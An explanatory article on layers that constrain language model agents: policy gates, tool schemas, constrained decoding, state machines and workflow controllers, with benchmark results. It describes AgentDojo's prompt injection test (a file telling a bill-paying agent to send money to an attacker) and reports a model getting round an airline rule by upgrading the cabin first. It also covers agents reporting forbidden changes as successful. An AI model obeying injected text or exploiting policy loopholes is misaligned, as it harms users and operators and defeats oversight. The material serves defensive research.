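# Declarative specification layers that constrain what deployed language model agents may do

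## What does a specification layer add to instructions in a prompt?

A language model agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing and calling software tools. Companies use such agents to answer customers, change bookings and issue refunds, and usually write the rules into a prompt, the text the model receives before the conversation starts. A specification layer holds some of those rules outside the model, in a machine-readable form that ordinary software enforces. The rules are typically declarative, meaning that they state what must be true (for example, that flights on a certain class of ticket cannot be changed) but not the steps for making it true.

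The same rule can be written as an English sentence in the prompt and as a few lines of code or data in the specification layer. The two versions differ in what happens when the model gets the rule wrong.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text, and other software has to turn that text into a changed booking. The developer writes a system prompt with general instructions and the company's policy, and attaches a description of each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model reads this and the conversation so far, then writes either a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. A program parses the call, runs the matching function against the company's database and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the whole text again, including the result, and writes the next message or call. The documentation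 of DSPy, a framework for building software around language models, calls this loop ReAct, for reasoning and acting.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides a test environment for customer service agents. One rule in its airline policy illustrates the problem with relying on instructions in a prompt: "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The policy goes into the system prompt below the instruction "Try to be helpful and always follow the policy." Shortly after the basic economy rule, the policy includes a warning that the API, the software behind the tools, does not check such rules, so the agent must make sure that they apply before calling it.

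Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly a day later. The model calls the get_reservation_details tool with the booking number, and the result includes the cabin class. The text the model reads now contains both the policy and the relevant fact. The booking stays as it is if the model writes a refusal, but if it writes a call to update_reservation_flights with the new date, the program runs the call and changes the flight.

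Nothing in this loop compares the call with the policy. The sentence about basic economy makes a refusal more likely, often much more likely, because developers train models to follow instructions. But it works only by influencing what the model writes next, which also depends on the customer's pleading, several dozen other rules and whatever the tools have returned. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies the underlying weakness: language models operate directly on text and lack a formal way to tell instructions from data. The operator can phrase a rule more firmly or repeat it in capitals, but the model may still not follow it.

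Now put a gate between the proposed call and its execution. When the model writes a call to update_reservation_flights, the gate first looks up the booking and evaluates a predicate, a condition that software can evaluate as true or false. In the simplest version the predicate is "the cabin is basic economy". If it is true, the function never runs and the model gets an error message with the reason, after which it can explain the refusal to the customer or try something else. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write such a gate as a function:

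$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}$$

The predicate does not take the model's reasoning or the customer's story as input. A customer may convince the model by claiming that an airline employee already approved the change, but the claim does not alter the cabin class in the database. The rule is a constraint because it blocks the call whenever the predicate is true, regardless of why the model wrote the call. The guarantee covers only that call, and how well the agent then handles the customer still depends on the model.

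### Tools that carry out forbidden calls

Reddy and colleagues call a tool policy-permissive if it executes any well-formed call, including one that the operator's policy forbids. The airline's flight-change tool is policy-permissive with respect to the basic economy rule. A self-enforcing tool checks the policy itself and returns an error when a call breaks it. In their example, from the retail domain of the same benchmark, the cancellation tool verifies that an order is still pending and that the reason for cancelling is valid. An agent that tries to cancel a delivered order gets an error and can correct itself, and the order does not change.

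On the airline's tool, the same kind of mistake produces a silent violation, a forbidden action that succeeds without any error. The agent correctly tells the customer that the new flight is confirmed. An operator who wanted to rerun failed conversations couldn't identify this one from the transcript, because no message marks it as a failure. Silent violations are common, at least for weaker models. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the small model gpt-4o-mini's failures on the airline tasks left the database in a wrong state with no tool error.

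A tool can enforce one rule and not another, so it is more useful to ask which of the operator's rules a tool checks than to sort whole tools into the two classes. The retail policy also requires the agent to list the details of a change and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it, but the retail tools do not check for the "yes". In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) put a gate in front of these tools, and 84% of the gate's 208 refusals concerned missing confirmations.

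An operator who controls the tool's code can add the missing check there, as Reddy and colleagues recommend. They recommend no gate at all where the tools already enforce their own preconditions. A separate gate makes more sense when another company supplies the tool, or when several agents with different policies share it.

Either way, someone has to get the predicate right, and the basic economy rule is harder than it looks. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy booking but allows changing the cabin, and update_reservation_flights does both. The rule that Yu and colleagues derived from the policy blocks every call to this tool for these bookings. When they replayed it on successful recorded conversations, it would have refused 15 calls, all of which were attempts to change only the cabin. Refusing these calls is over-blocking, because the policy permits them. A better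 predicate would compare the flights in the call with those on the booking and block the call only if they differ.

The basic economy rule is state-decidable, meaning that software can check it from the call's arguments and recorded facts, without judgement. So are many other rules in the same policy, such as those that limit a reservation to five passengers, forbid adding insurance after the initial booking, and forbid changing cabins once any of the flights has departed. The rule against giving "subjective recommendations or comments" does need judgement, because the database has no field showing whether a sentence was subjective. The confirmation rule is only partly checkable, since software can find the word "yes" in the customer's last message more easily than it can establish what the customer was agreeing to. Rules that need judgement stay in the prompt or go to a second language model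 that acts as a judge, which can also make mistakes.

### Where the layers act

The four main kinds of specification layer intervene at different points of the loop. Typed tool schemas restrict the form of a call, for instance by accepting only the three cabin classes that the airline sells. State machines and workflow graphs restrict the order of steps, so that the agent cannot change a booking before it has identified the customer. Task worksheets list what the agent must find out, when each item applies and what should happen once it is known. Policy engines check each proposed call against explicit rules to decide whether it may run, as in the basic economy gate.

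All of these specification layers make an agent more predictable, but a predictable agent is not necessarily aligned. In a deployment like the airline's, an aligned agent does what its operator and users legitimately want. That excludes helping a customer cancel a stranger's booking or helping the airline hide a refund it owes. A specification can record only the part of what the operator wants that somebody thought of and managed to write down.

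Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, got around the basic economy rule on this benchmark. The expected response was to refuse the flight change. But the policy lets basic economy customers change cabin, so the model upgraded the cabin first and then modified the flights. In its announcement, which the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) quotes, Anthropic called this "an insightful (and legitimate) way to solve the problem". Anthropic's system card for the model, however, discusses the benchmark in a section titled "Policy loophole discovery in agentic tasks".

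A precise gate would allow the upgrade, because the policy does, and would then allow the flight change, because the booking would no longer be basic economy. The cruder rule that blocks every use of the tool would stop the manoeuvre at its first step, but only by accident, and it would also block upgrades for customers who just want a better seat. The written rule does not specify whether the airline meant to let basic economy customers buy flexibility by upgrading or to deny it to them altogether, and moving the rule from a prompt into software does not resolve this.

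### The benchmarks τ-bench, τ²-bench and AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on specification layers comes from a small family of tests. The company Sierra released τ-bench in 2024, with retail and airline domains, and its successor τ²-bench in 2025. In both, the agent has a policy and a set of tools, and another language model plays the customer, gradually revealing details from a written scenario. In τ²-bench, the retail domain has 115 tasks. The airline domain has 50 tasks, a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and twelve tools, six of which are read-only and six of which can write. τ²-bench also adds a telecom domain with 114 tasks, in which the simulated customer has tools too and can, for example, switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone when the agent suggests it.

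These benchmarks are suitable for studying silent violations because of how they score agents. In the retail and airline tasks, the central test compares the final state of the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. An agent that changes a basic economy flight therefore fails the task even if it reports success. On some airline tasks the agent should refuse the request, so the expected database is unchanged. The telecom tasks instead use assertions about the final state, such as "the service is connected".

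Because of that last feature, an agent can pass such tasks by doing nothing. In one experiment by Yu and colleagues, a Llama-3.3-70B agent behind a gate passed 46.8% of its airline runs while making about one database change per nine runs, so at least a third of all its runs passed without a change. A rising score on this domain can mean that the agent serves customers better or that it more often makes no changes to the database.

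Final-state scoring also misses violations that leave the data correct, such as making the right change without asking for confirmation. Yu and colleagues found at least one violation in 52 of 239 successful retail runs without a gate, although most of these no longer count if a single "yes" may cover several announced changes.

The simulated customers make mistakes too. Barres and colleagues had people check 100 airline conversations and found errors by the simulated customer in 47 of them, 13 serious enough to keep the agent from completing the task. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline domain, 24 of the 50 original tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Princeton now bases its main results on a cleaned subset, and τ²-bench has since corrected its own airline tasks, so scores from different versions are not comparable. These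 problems have much less effect on comparisons between an agent with a layer and the same agent without one on the same tasks.

The airline domain is still not solved. The top score on OpenRouter's *tau2 bench airline* page, which tracks continuous reruns of the test, was Claude Fable 5's 79.9% on October 29, 2026. Some of the remaining failures will be due to errors by the simulated customer, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone how many are policy violations.

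AgentDojo, by researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, hoping to redirect it. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the file might contain a passage telling the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The user is honest and the operator's tools work as intended, but the agent receives the hostile text as the result of an ordinary tool call.

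The benchmark has four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. Each security test case pairs a user task with an injection task from the same environment. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, for 240 pairs. Slack adds 105, travel 140 and banking 144, for a total of 629 cases over 97 user tasks. Small deterministic programs inspect the environment afterwards to check whether the user's task and the attacker's task succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

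Researchers who use the AgentDojo benchmark report three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A low attack success rate means little without the utility figures, since an agent that cannot complete a bank transfer for its user cannot complete one for the attacker either. In the original 2024 tests, the more capable models were easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that this was because less capable models failed at the attacker's tasks too. Researchers still use the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through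 all four environments.

Unlike τ²-bench, AgentDojo has no written company policy, so anyone who wants to test a specification layer on it must first write one. Yu and colleagues, for example, wrote a page of rules for each environment. Whoever writes the rules will almost certainly know what the attacks look like, so a good result on AgentDojo depends on the author of the rules as well as on the layer.

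### Measuring consistency with pass^k

An agent that follows the basic economy rule in three conversations out of five is not much use to an airline, even though its average looks respectable. The developers of τ-bench introduced a measure for this, pass^k: the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. Researchers estimate it by running every task n times and counting the successes c. The estimate for one task is

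$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the mean over all tasks. The denominator counts the ways to choose k of the n attempts, and the numerator counts the choices that contain only successes.

If a task succeeds in 3 of 5 attempts, the estimate for k = 1 is 3/5, or 0.60. For k = 2, 3 of the 10 possible pairs of attempts are both successes, so the estimate is 0.30. For k = 3 it is 1/10, and for k = 4 it is zero because only three attempts succeeded.

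Squaring the observed success rate, which gives 0.36 for k = 2, produces an estimate that is too high on average. If the true chance of success is p, the expected value of (c/n)² is p² + p(1−p)/n, which exceeds p² unless p is 0 or 1. Counting the share of pairs in which both attempts succeed avoids this bias. Each pair of independent attempts has probability p² of succeeding twice, so the expected share is exactly p². The same argument works for groups of any size k up to n.

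Pass^k distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 60% chance of success on every task. Both have a pass^1 of 0.60, but at k = 5 the first agent still scores 0.60 and the second scores about 0.08. The operator can test the first agent to find the tasks it fails and send those to a human. The second agent may fail on any booking, including one that it handled correctly the day before.

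## What do typed tool schemas guarantee, and what do they leave open?

A model cannot call a tool until somebody describes it, so nearly every agent already has the simplest kind of specification layer. The developer gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and a tool schema, which is a typed description of its arguments. Vendors call this arrangement function calling or tool use. Most of them write the schema in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing data in JSON, the text format that much web software uses to exchange data. A simplified, illustrative declaration of the airline's flight-change tool could look like this:

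```json
{
  "name": "update_reservation_flights",
  "description": "Change the flights or cabin of a reservation.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "reservation_id": {"type": "string"},
      "cabin": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["basic_economy", "economy", "business"]
      },
      "flights": {
        "type": "array",
        "items": {
          "type": "object",
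          "properties": {
            "flight_number": {"type": "string"},
            "date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
          },
          "required": ["flight_number", "date"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      },
      "payment_id": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["reservation_id", "cabin", "flights", "payment_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
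  }
}
```

The keyword "type" sets the kind of value a field accepts, "enum" lists the only values allowed, and "required" names the fields that every call must contain. Setting "additionalProperties" to false rules out fields that the schema does not define.

The model reads the schema as text and may not follow it correctly unless software enforces it. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* page gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers but receives "two". Software can check the finished call and return an error if it is invalid, in which case the model has to try again. It can also use constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens as the model writes. Setting a "strict" flag on a tool turns on constrained decoding in Anthropic's API, and AWS offers the same flag on Bedrock.

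### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding intervenes just before the pick. It sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and rescales the others so that they again add up to one:

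$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid s_{<t})\; m(s_t)}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s} P(s \mid s_{<t})\; m(s)$$

Here $s_{<t}$ is the text so far, the mask $m$ is 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for others, and $Z_t$ is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens.

The difficulty is computing the mask fast enough. A simple engine tests the whole vocabulary at every step, which means 50,257 tokens even for the small model GPT-2. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) showed how to do this work in advance, and later engines build on the same idea. The engine translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid, and turns the grammar into an automaton. The automaton reads text one character at a time and moves between states, each of which determines what may come next. For every state, the engine stores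 the tokens that can still lead to a complete valid text. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if a complete valid text can be reached from it, and dead otherwise. During generation, the engine tracks the current state and looks up its list of tokens, which takes constant time on average. JSON objects can contain other objects to any depth, so handling the full JSON grammar also requires a stack that records which brackets are still open.

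The cabin field shows the mask at work. Suppose a customer asks for premium economy, which the airline does not sell, and the model starts a call anyway. It has written everything up to the opening quotation mark of the cabin value, and its probabilities for the next token (invented for this example) are:

| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| premium | 0.60 | 0 |
| economy | 0.20 | 0.50 |
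| business | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| basic | 0.05 | 0.125 |

If the program picks "economy", the automaton moves to a state that allows only the closing quotation mark. After "basic", the only valid continuation is "_economy". Real vocabularies also contain fragments such as "eco", which the mask allows because they can still lead to a permitted value.

The mask accounts for only the next step, which distorts the model's probabilities. Suppose that after "economy" the unconstrained model would close the quotation half the time and write "_plus" the other half. It would then produce the full value "economy" with probability 0.10, "business" with 0.15 and "basic_economy" with 0.05. Among these valid values, "business" would come up half the time and "economy" a third of the time. With step-by-step masking, "economy" comes up half the time, because the model chooses it before the mask rules out "_plus".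 Some sampling methods come closer to the undistorted probabilities but need more computation.

Neither distribution helps this customer, though, because the agent should have explained that the airline has no premium economy. Instead, the mask turned a visibly invalid call into a valid booking change.

### How completely the engines enforce a schema

Willard and Louf released their method in a library called Outlines. Other widely used open-source engines are Guidance, XGrammar and llama.cpp's grammar module. vLLM, a popular program for running open models, lists Outlines, Guidance, XGrammar and lm-format-enforcer as options on the *structured outputs* page of its documentation.

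The engines differ in how much of JSON Schema they support. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested four open-source engines and the built-in engines of OpenAI and Google's Gemini. The coverage columns below give the share of schemas for which the output was valid. "Hard" schemas have between 100 and 500 fields.

| Engine | Function-call schemas | Hard GitHub schemas | Milliseconds per token |
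|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 13% | 15.4 |
| Guidance | 96% | 41% | 6.4 |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 39% | 30.0 |
| Outlines | 95% | 3% | 30.3 |
| XGrammar | 93% | 28% | separate set-up |
| OpenAI | 89% | 9% | not measured |
| Gemini | 86% | under 1% | not measured |

The coverage figures for OpenAI and Gemini come from those companies' own models, while those for the other engines come from a Llama model with one billion parameters, so the two groups are not directly comparable. The speeds are medians for function-call schemas on a larger Llama model. Guidance was faster than unconstrained generation because it skips the model wherever the grammar allows only one continuation, such as "_economy" after "basic". Outlines needed about 3.5 seconds to compile a typical function-call schema before it could start. According to vLLM, XGrammar moved grammar compilation from Python into C to save time.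 The versions tested are from early 2025, and the ranking may well have changed since.

Most tools have only a few arguments, so the function-call column matters most for agents, and all the engines do reasonably well there. They fail in different ways, however. OpenAI and Gemini rejected many schemas outright, but their output always complied with the function-call schemas they accepted. XGrammar instead accepted schemas that it did not fully enforce. On the official JSON Schema test suite, it let through invalid data in 38 of 45 feature categories, compared with one for Guidance. Geng and colleagues call such an engine under-constrained. For a specification layer, this is worse than rejecting the schema, because the operator gets no sign that the engine is ignoring a rule.

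According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* page, its interface cannot enforce recursive schemas, numerical minimums and maximums, limits on string length, or most limits on list length, and it returns an error if a schema includes them. JSON Schema can express the airline's rule of at most five passengers per reservation as a maximum length for the passenger list, but the interface rejects that limit, so the developer has to check the list afterwards. The interface also limits each request to 20 strict tools and 24 optional parameters, because complicated schemas compile into very large grammars.

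Even with a supported schema, the output may not match if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or reaches its token limit before finishing. The model may also return an enumerated value with different capitalisation, without raising an error. A program that compares cabin names exactly could mishandle such a value, so it still makes sense to validate the call on arrival.

### Valid calls that are forbidden or false

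With those exceptions, constrained decoding guarantees that a call parses and that its values have the right types. It does not guarantee that the values are right. Consider this call to the airline's tool:

```json
{
  "reservation_id": "QX7P2M",
  "cabin": "basic_economy",
  "flights": [{"flight_number": "HAT204", "date": "2026-12-18"}],
  "payment_id": "card_4417"
}
```

The call matches the schema in every respect, but it still breaks the airline's policy if QX7P2M is a basic economy booking for December 17. If the customer has an economy ticket and asked for the 19th, the policy may allow a change, but the date is wrong. If QX7P2M belongs to somebody else, the agent is about to change the wrong person's flight. A schema can require six letters and digits in a reservation number, but it can't require that the booking exists or that it belongs to the person in the conversation.

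A schema has no access to the database that records the cabin of an existing booking, so it cannot enforce the rule that no one may change basic economy flights. That rule needs a gate, which can use the database to check whether a well-formed call may run.

Tightening the schema by deleting "basic_economy" from the list of cabins would prevent the call above, but it would also prevent a legitimate downgrade from economy. Under constrained decoding, a model that was about to write "basic_economy" would have to write "economy" or "business" instead, which could replace a forbidden flight change with an upgrade that the customer never asked for. An engine that checks the finished call and returns an error at least allows the model to generate a different response.

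Researchers have started to measure whether values are correct separately from whether the output follows the schema, as in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026). *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) identifies "wrong answer, valid schema" as the concerning case for small models. According to the summary in *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), Ray used a calendar task that resembles a tool call to compare a schema in the prompt with one that the decoder enforced. Both always produced valid output, but they differed in how often the call was correct.

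### Does a required format make models reason worse?

Requiring a model to follow a schema could make its output valid but its values less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported such a loss. The study tested five models on reasoning and classification tasks, varying how strictly they had to follow a format such as JSON. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75% in free text, 65% when the prompt asked for JSON and 49% when the prompt also prescribed a schema. Classification performance often stayed the same or improved, probably because the format narrowed the choice of answers.

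The order of the output fields explains part of the effect. In one reasoning task, every response from GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model gave its answer before doing any reasoning. *Say What You Mean* (Kurt, 2024) objected to the study on behalf of .txt, the company that makes Outlines and so has an obvious interest in the matter. According to Geng and colleagues, Kurt blamed poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. When Geng and colleagues reran three of the reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, all four open-source engines matched or beat unconstrained generation, with gains of up to about four percentage points.

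Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They ran six open-weight models on the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while constrained decoding accounted for a loss of only 1.6. The likely reason is that a format request changes how much the model writes. Structured answers were typically 162 tokens shorter than free ones, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two.

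Three of the four closed models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, showed little or no loss from the format request. GPT-5.4 nano, one of the three, still lost 59 points on mathematics when a grammar forced it to write XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It had no such trouble with JSON, which suggests that grammar constraints work best on formats familiar from training.

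The newest measurements, by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, come with a short proof that masking the answer cannot lower accuracy by itself. Keep the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and let $Y^*$ be the correct answer. At each step on the way to $Y^*$, the mask divides the probability of the correct token by $Z_t$, which is never more than one. So, provided that the schema permits $Y^*$,

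$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\geq\; P(Y^*)$$

The same inequality applies to every wrong answer the schema permits. In the cabin example, all three cabins became more likely, though the customer wanted none of them. The proof also doesn't cover the case where the reasoning is part of the JSON, because the mask can then change the reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that included information about the answer, such as that it had exactly four letters. Models still sometimes did worse when they reasoned inside JSON than in free text. When asked to join the last letters of names, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% inside JSON and 90% when it reasoned freely first, although the older Qwen3-8B did better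 inside JSON.

So Tam and colleagues were right that accuracy can fall, but the decoder mostly wasn't the cause. The loss is probably small for tool calls with current models, which can think before they write a few short arguments. Anthropic's grammar for JSON responses doesn't constrain the model's thinking, and the company now advises against a schema field for step-by-step reasoning because such a field may trigger a refusal. But there is little direct evidence on tool calls, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, where the constraints encode correctness as well as presentation.

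### Tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives tool descriptions a common form across vendors. A server offers tools, and a client in the agent's software requests the list. Under the protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification, each entry has a name, an input schema in JSON Schema, and usually a description. It may also have annotations about the tool's behaviour and an output schema for its results. The airline could publish its twelve tools once, and any compatible agent could use them.

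The annotations are hints about a tool's behavior, such as whether it only reads data or interacts with outside parties. In a blog post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) explains that most of them help a client decide whether to ask the user to confirm a call. The defaults are cautious, so a client should assume that a tool without annotations can change things.

Whoever runs the server writes the tool annotations, and the protocol has no mechanism for checking them against the tool's code, so a tool annotated as read-only can still cancel bookings. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification already advised the same caution about descriptions of tool behaviour in general. The model reads these descriptions as text, so a malicious server could also use them for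 prompt injection.

Enforcement has to happen where the tool runs. The specification requires servers to validate all inputs and control access, and it allows them to omit tools the caller isn't permitted to use. It also distinguishes malformed requests from calls that break a business rule, such as its example of a departure date in the past. For the latter, the server returns an error as the tool's result, and the client should pass it to the model so that the model can correct itself. An airline tool could refuse a change to a basic economy flight in the same way, but a client cannot tell from the published schema whether the server makes that check.

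## How do state machines and workflow graphs keep an agent to a procedure?

A gate on the flight-change tool can check a booking's cabin class, but much of an airline's procedure concerns the order of steps. The agent must identify the customer before it opens a booking and get a "yes" before it changes anything. Software can enforce an order only if it records how far the conversation has progressed, and the standard way to do this is with a finite state machine.

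A finite state machine has a fixed set of states, one of which is current at any moment. Events, such as a message from the customer or a result from a tool, can move it from one state to another. Each permitted move is a transition, and a transition may have a guard, a predicate that must be true before the move can happen. A machine for flight changes, simplified for illustration, could look like this:

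| State | What the agent can do there | Guard for moving on | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Ask for the customer's ID and look it up | The ID exists | Retrieve |
| Retrieve | Ask for the booking number and open the booking | The booking belongs to this customer | Check |
| Check | Nothing (code reads the booking) | The cabin is not basic economy | Confirm |
| Confirm | Search for flights and list the details of the change | The customer said "yes" to these details | Write |
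| Write | Call update_reservation_flights | The call succeeded | End |

If the cabin is basic economy, another transition leads from Check to a state where the agent explains the refusal. The model has the flight-change tool only in the Write state, so it can't change the flight before then, even if the customer persuades it to try. Most of the guards compare recorded facts, but the customer's "yes" still needs interpreting.

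A list of which tool may follow which would be weaker than a state machine. *Turnslide* (2026), which uses state machines to generate synthetic conversations, gives the example of a car whose engine may start only when the doors are locked and the brake is pressed. The list would check only the previous call, which can establish at most one of those facts, whereas a state can record both.

### Where the model sits

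A designer can use the model within a state for a small job, such as finding the booking number in the customer's message. The model can also choose the next state from those the machine currently permits. Or it can propose any step, and a controller checks each proposal against the procedure.

*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a mixture of the first two arrangements. One task was to answer 1,034 questions by querying databases in SQL. The state machine always begins by listing the tables. It then moves through states for inspecting the columns, writing a query and verifying the answer, with a separate state for errors. Most transitions depend on simple string matching, so an error message leads to the error state and a successful query leads to verification. In the verification state, the model itself judges whether the answer is good enough to submit.

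With GPT-3.5, the state machine raised the success rate from 50.7% to 63.7% compared with a standard ReAct prompt, and the total cost fell from $17.70 to $3.82. The cost fell mainly because prompts were shorter, since each state needs only the instructions for its own step. Wu and colleagues also rewrote the ReAct prompt to describe the better procedure. That alone raised the success rate to 57.7%, so about half of the gain came from the procedure itself. With GPT-4, the rewritten prompt did not help, but the state machine still raised the success rate by nine points. Removing the error state or the column-inspection state lowered the success rate by five to six points with GPT-3.5. *MarkovSim* (2026) follows the same design for an agent that runs engineering simulations.

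*SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer decide whether code or the model picks the transition. Under a rule-based policy, code picks it based on the current state and stored results. Under a model-based policy, the model is given a description of the state and the recent history, and selects from a list of available transitions. Guards can remove options from the list, and if only one remains, the software takes it without calling the model. In the airline's case, the model could choose between searching for another flight and asking for confirmation, but Write would not be on the list before the "yes".

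These machines beat direct prompting in 12 of 15 cases, covering three tasks with five models each. The smaller models always improved, but the larger ones improved in only three of six cases, and GPT-4o got slightly worse at writing code and answering questions about scenes. For the scene questions, Chen and colleagues also varied how much freedom the model had. A machine that let the model choose each operation beat a more scripted one for four of the five models, and prescribing the usual order of operations helped only the two strongest. There is apparently no general answer to how much choice the model should have when the aim is a correct answer. The case for using code to control transitions is much stronger when the aim is to enforce a rule, because a rule-based transition always gives the same result for the same recorded facts.

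*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents follow a company's rules, which neither earlier study did. It tested customer support in telecoms, online retail and loans. One agent had the entire procedure in its prompt as if-then statements. The other was given one step at a time, with only that step's tools. After each tool result, code evaluated a condition such as "the risk level is acceptable" to select the next step. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, unnecessary or out of order. GPT-4o averaged 0.564 with the long prompt and 0.717 with the state machine. The smaller GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.649 with the state machine, higher than GPT-4o with the long prompt.

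When the customer had all the necessary information and every tool worked, GPT-4o scored 0.87 with both the long prompt and the state machine. When a tool failed, it scored 0.51 with the long prompt and 0.86 with the state machine, because the agent with the long prompt often carried on as if the tool had worked. The models tested are old, and newer ones probably handle failed calls better. The scoring also favours the state machine somewhat, since the answer key comes from the same graph that the machine executes.

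### Workflow engines as a model for agents

Data engineers use similar tools, workflow engines such as Apache Airflow. The designer draws a graph of which steps depend on which, and the engine starts each step once the steps it depends on have finished. Many companies now build agents this way. According to *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026), frameworks such as LangGraph and Microsoft's Agent Framework look different to the developer but all construct the same kind of graph, in which nodes are steps and edges pass on data and control. The general argument for these graphs, given in *LLM-as-Code* (2026), is that loops, branches and sequences have to run exactly as specified, and sampling from a language model cannot guarantee that.

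The analogy has limits, though. An ordinary job usually gives the same output for the same input, so an engine can retry it after a network failure, but a step that calls a language model may return nonsense without raising an error. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) therefore adds a check on every step's output and a recovery procedure that treats faulty reasoning differently from a temporary technical fault.

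Classic engines also use acyclic graphs, in which no path leads back to an earlier step. This works for a nightly data job but not for a conversation in which a customer wants to change the date again. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) starts from business process diagrams, which may contain loops, and assigns separate agents to the tasks and the branching points.

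### FlowAgent: free choice with checks before and after

Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *FlowAgent*, tried to keep the order of a procedure without drawing every path through it. Their agent chooses its own next step, and controllers supervise the choice. The designer writes the workflow in a procedure description language, or PDL, which lists the tools and the kinds of answer the agent may give. Each entry can name preconditions, meaning steps that must come first. Their main example is booking a hospital appointment. An airline version could look like this:

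```yaml
APIs:
  - name: find_customer
    pre: []
  - name: get_booking
    pre: [find_customer]
  - name: check_eligibility
    pre: [get_booking]
  - name: update_flights
    pre: [check_eligibility]
ANSWERs:
  - name: report_result
    pre: [update_flights]
  - name: answer_other_questions
```

A second part of the file describes the procedure in pseudocode and ordinary language, including what to do if a check fails. The model receives the whole file in its prompt.

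Before the model chooses a step, a pre-decision controller identifies which steps are not yet available and lists them in the prompt. Shi and colleagues call this soft control because the model can ignore it. After the model proposes a step, a post-decision controller checks the preconditions and rejects the step if any are unmet. The model receives the reason and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Other controllers limit repeated calls and the length of the conversation.

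The agent can handle a customer who switches to another booking halfway through, because it can call get_booking again at any point after find_customer. The precondition on report_result is meant to stop the agent from announcing a change it has not made. It is unclear how reliably this works, because in the published prompt the model replies to the user in plain text, without stating what kind of answer it is giving.

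The preconditions also name earlier steps but not their results, so check_eligibility counts as done even if the booking was ineligible or the check was for a different booking. The instruction to stop if the booking is ineligible is in the pseudocode, which only the model reads. An airline would still need a guard or gate that checks the cabin class.

To measure compliance, Shi and colleagues used 56 workflows from their own company's business and two public collections of service dialogues, STAR and SGD. In one test, the agent predicted the next step of a reference conversation. In the other, it talked to a simulated user, and a language model judged whether the agent achieved the user's main goal. To measure flexibility, they repeated both tests with users who left the workflow by changing their request, skipping or revisiting steps, or giving irrelevant answers. The table shows success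 rates in whole conversations with GPT-4o, where "best prompt" is the best of three prompts that contained the workflow but no controllers.

| | Company workflows | STAR | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative users, best prompt | 62.5% | 40.2% | 34.6% |
| Cooperative users, FlowAgent | 67.7% | 42.8% | 32.8% |
| Users who leave the workflow, best prompt | 18.2% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
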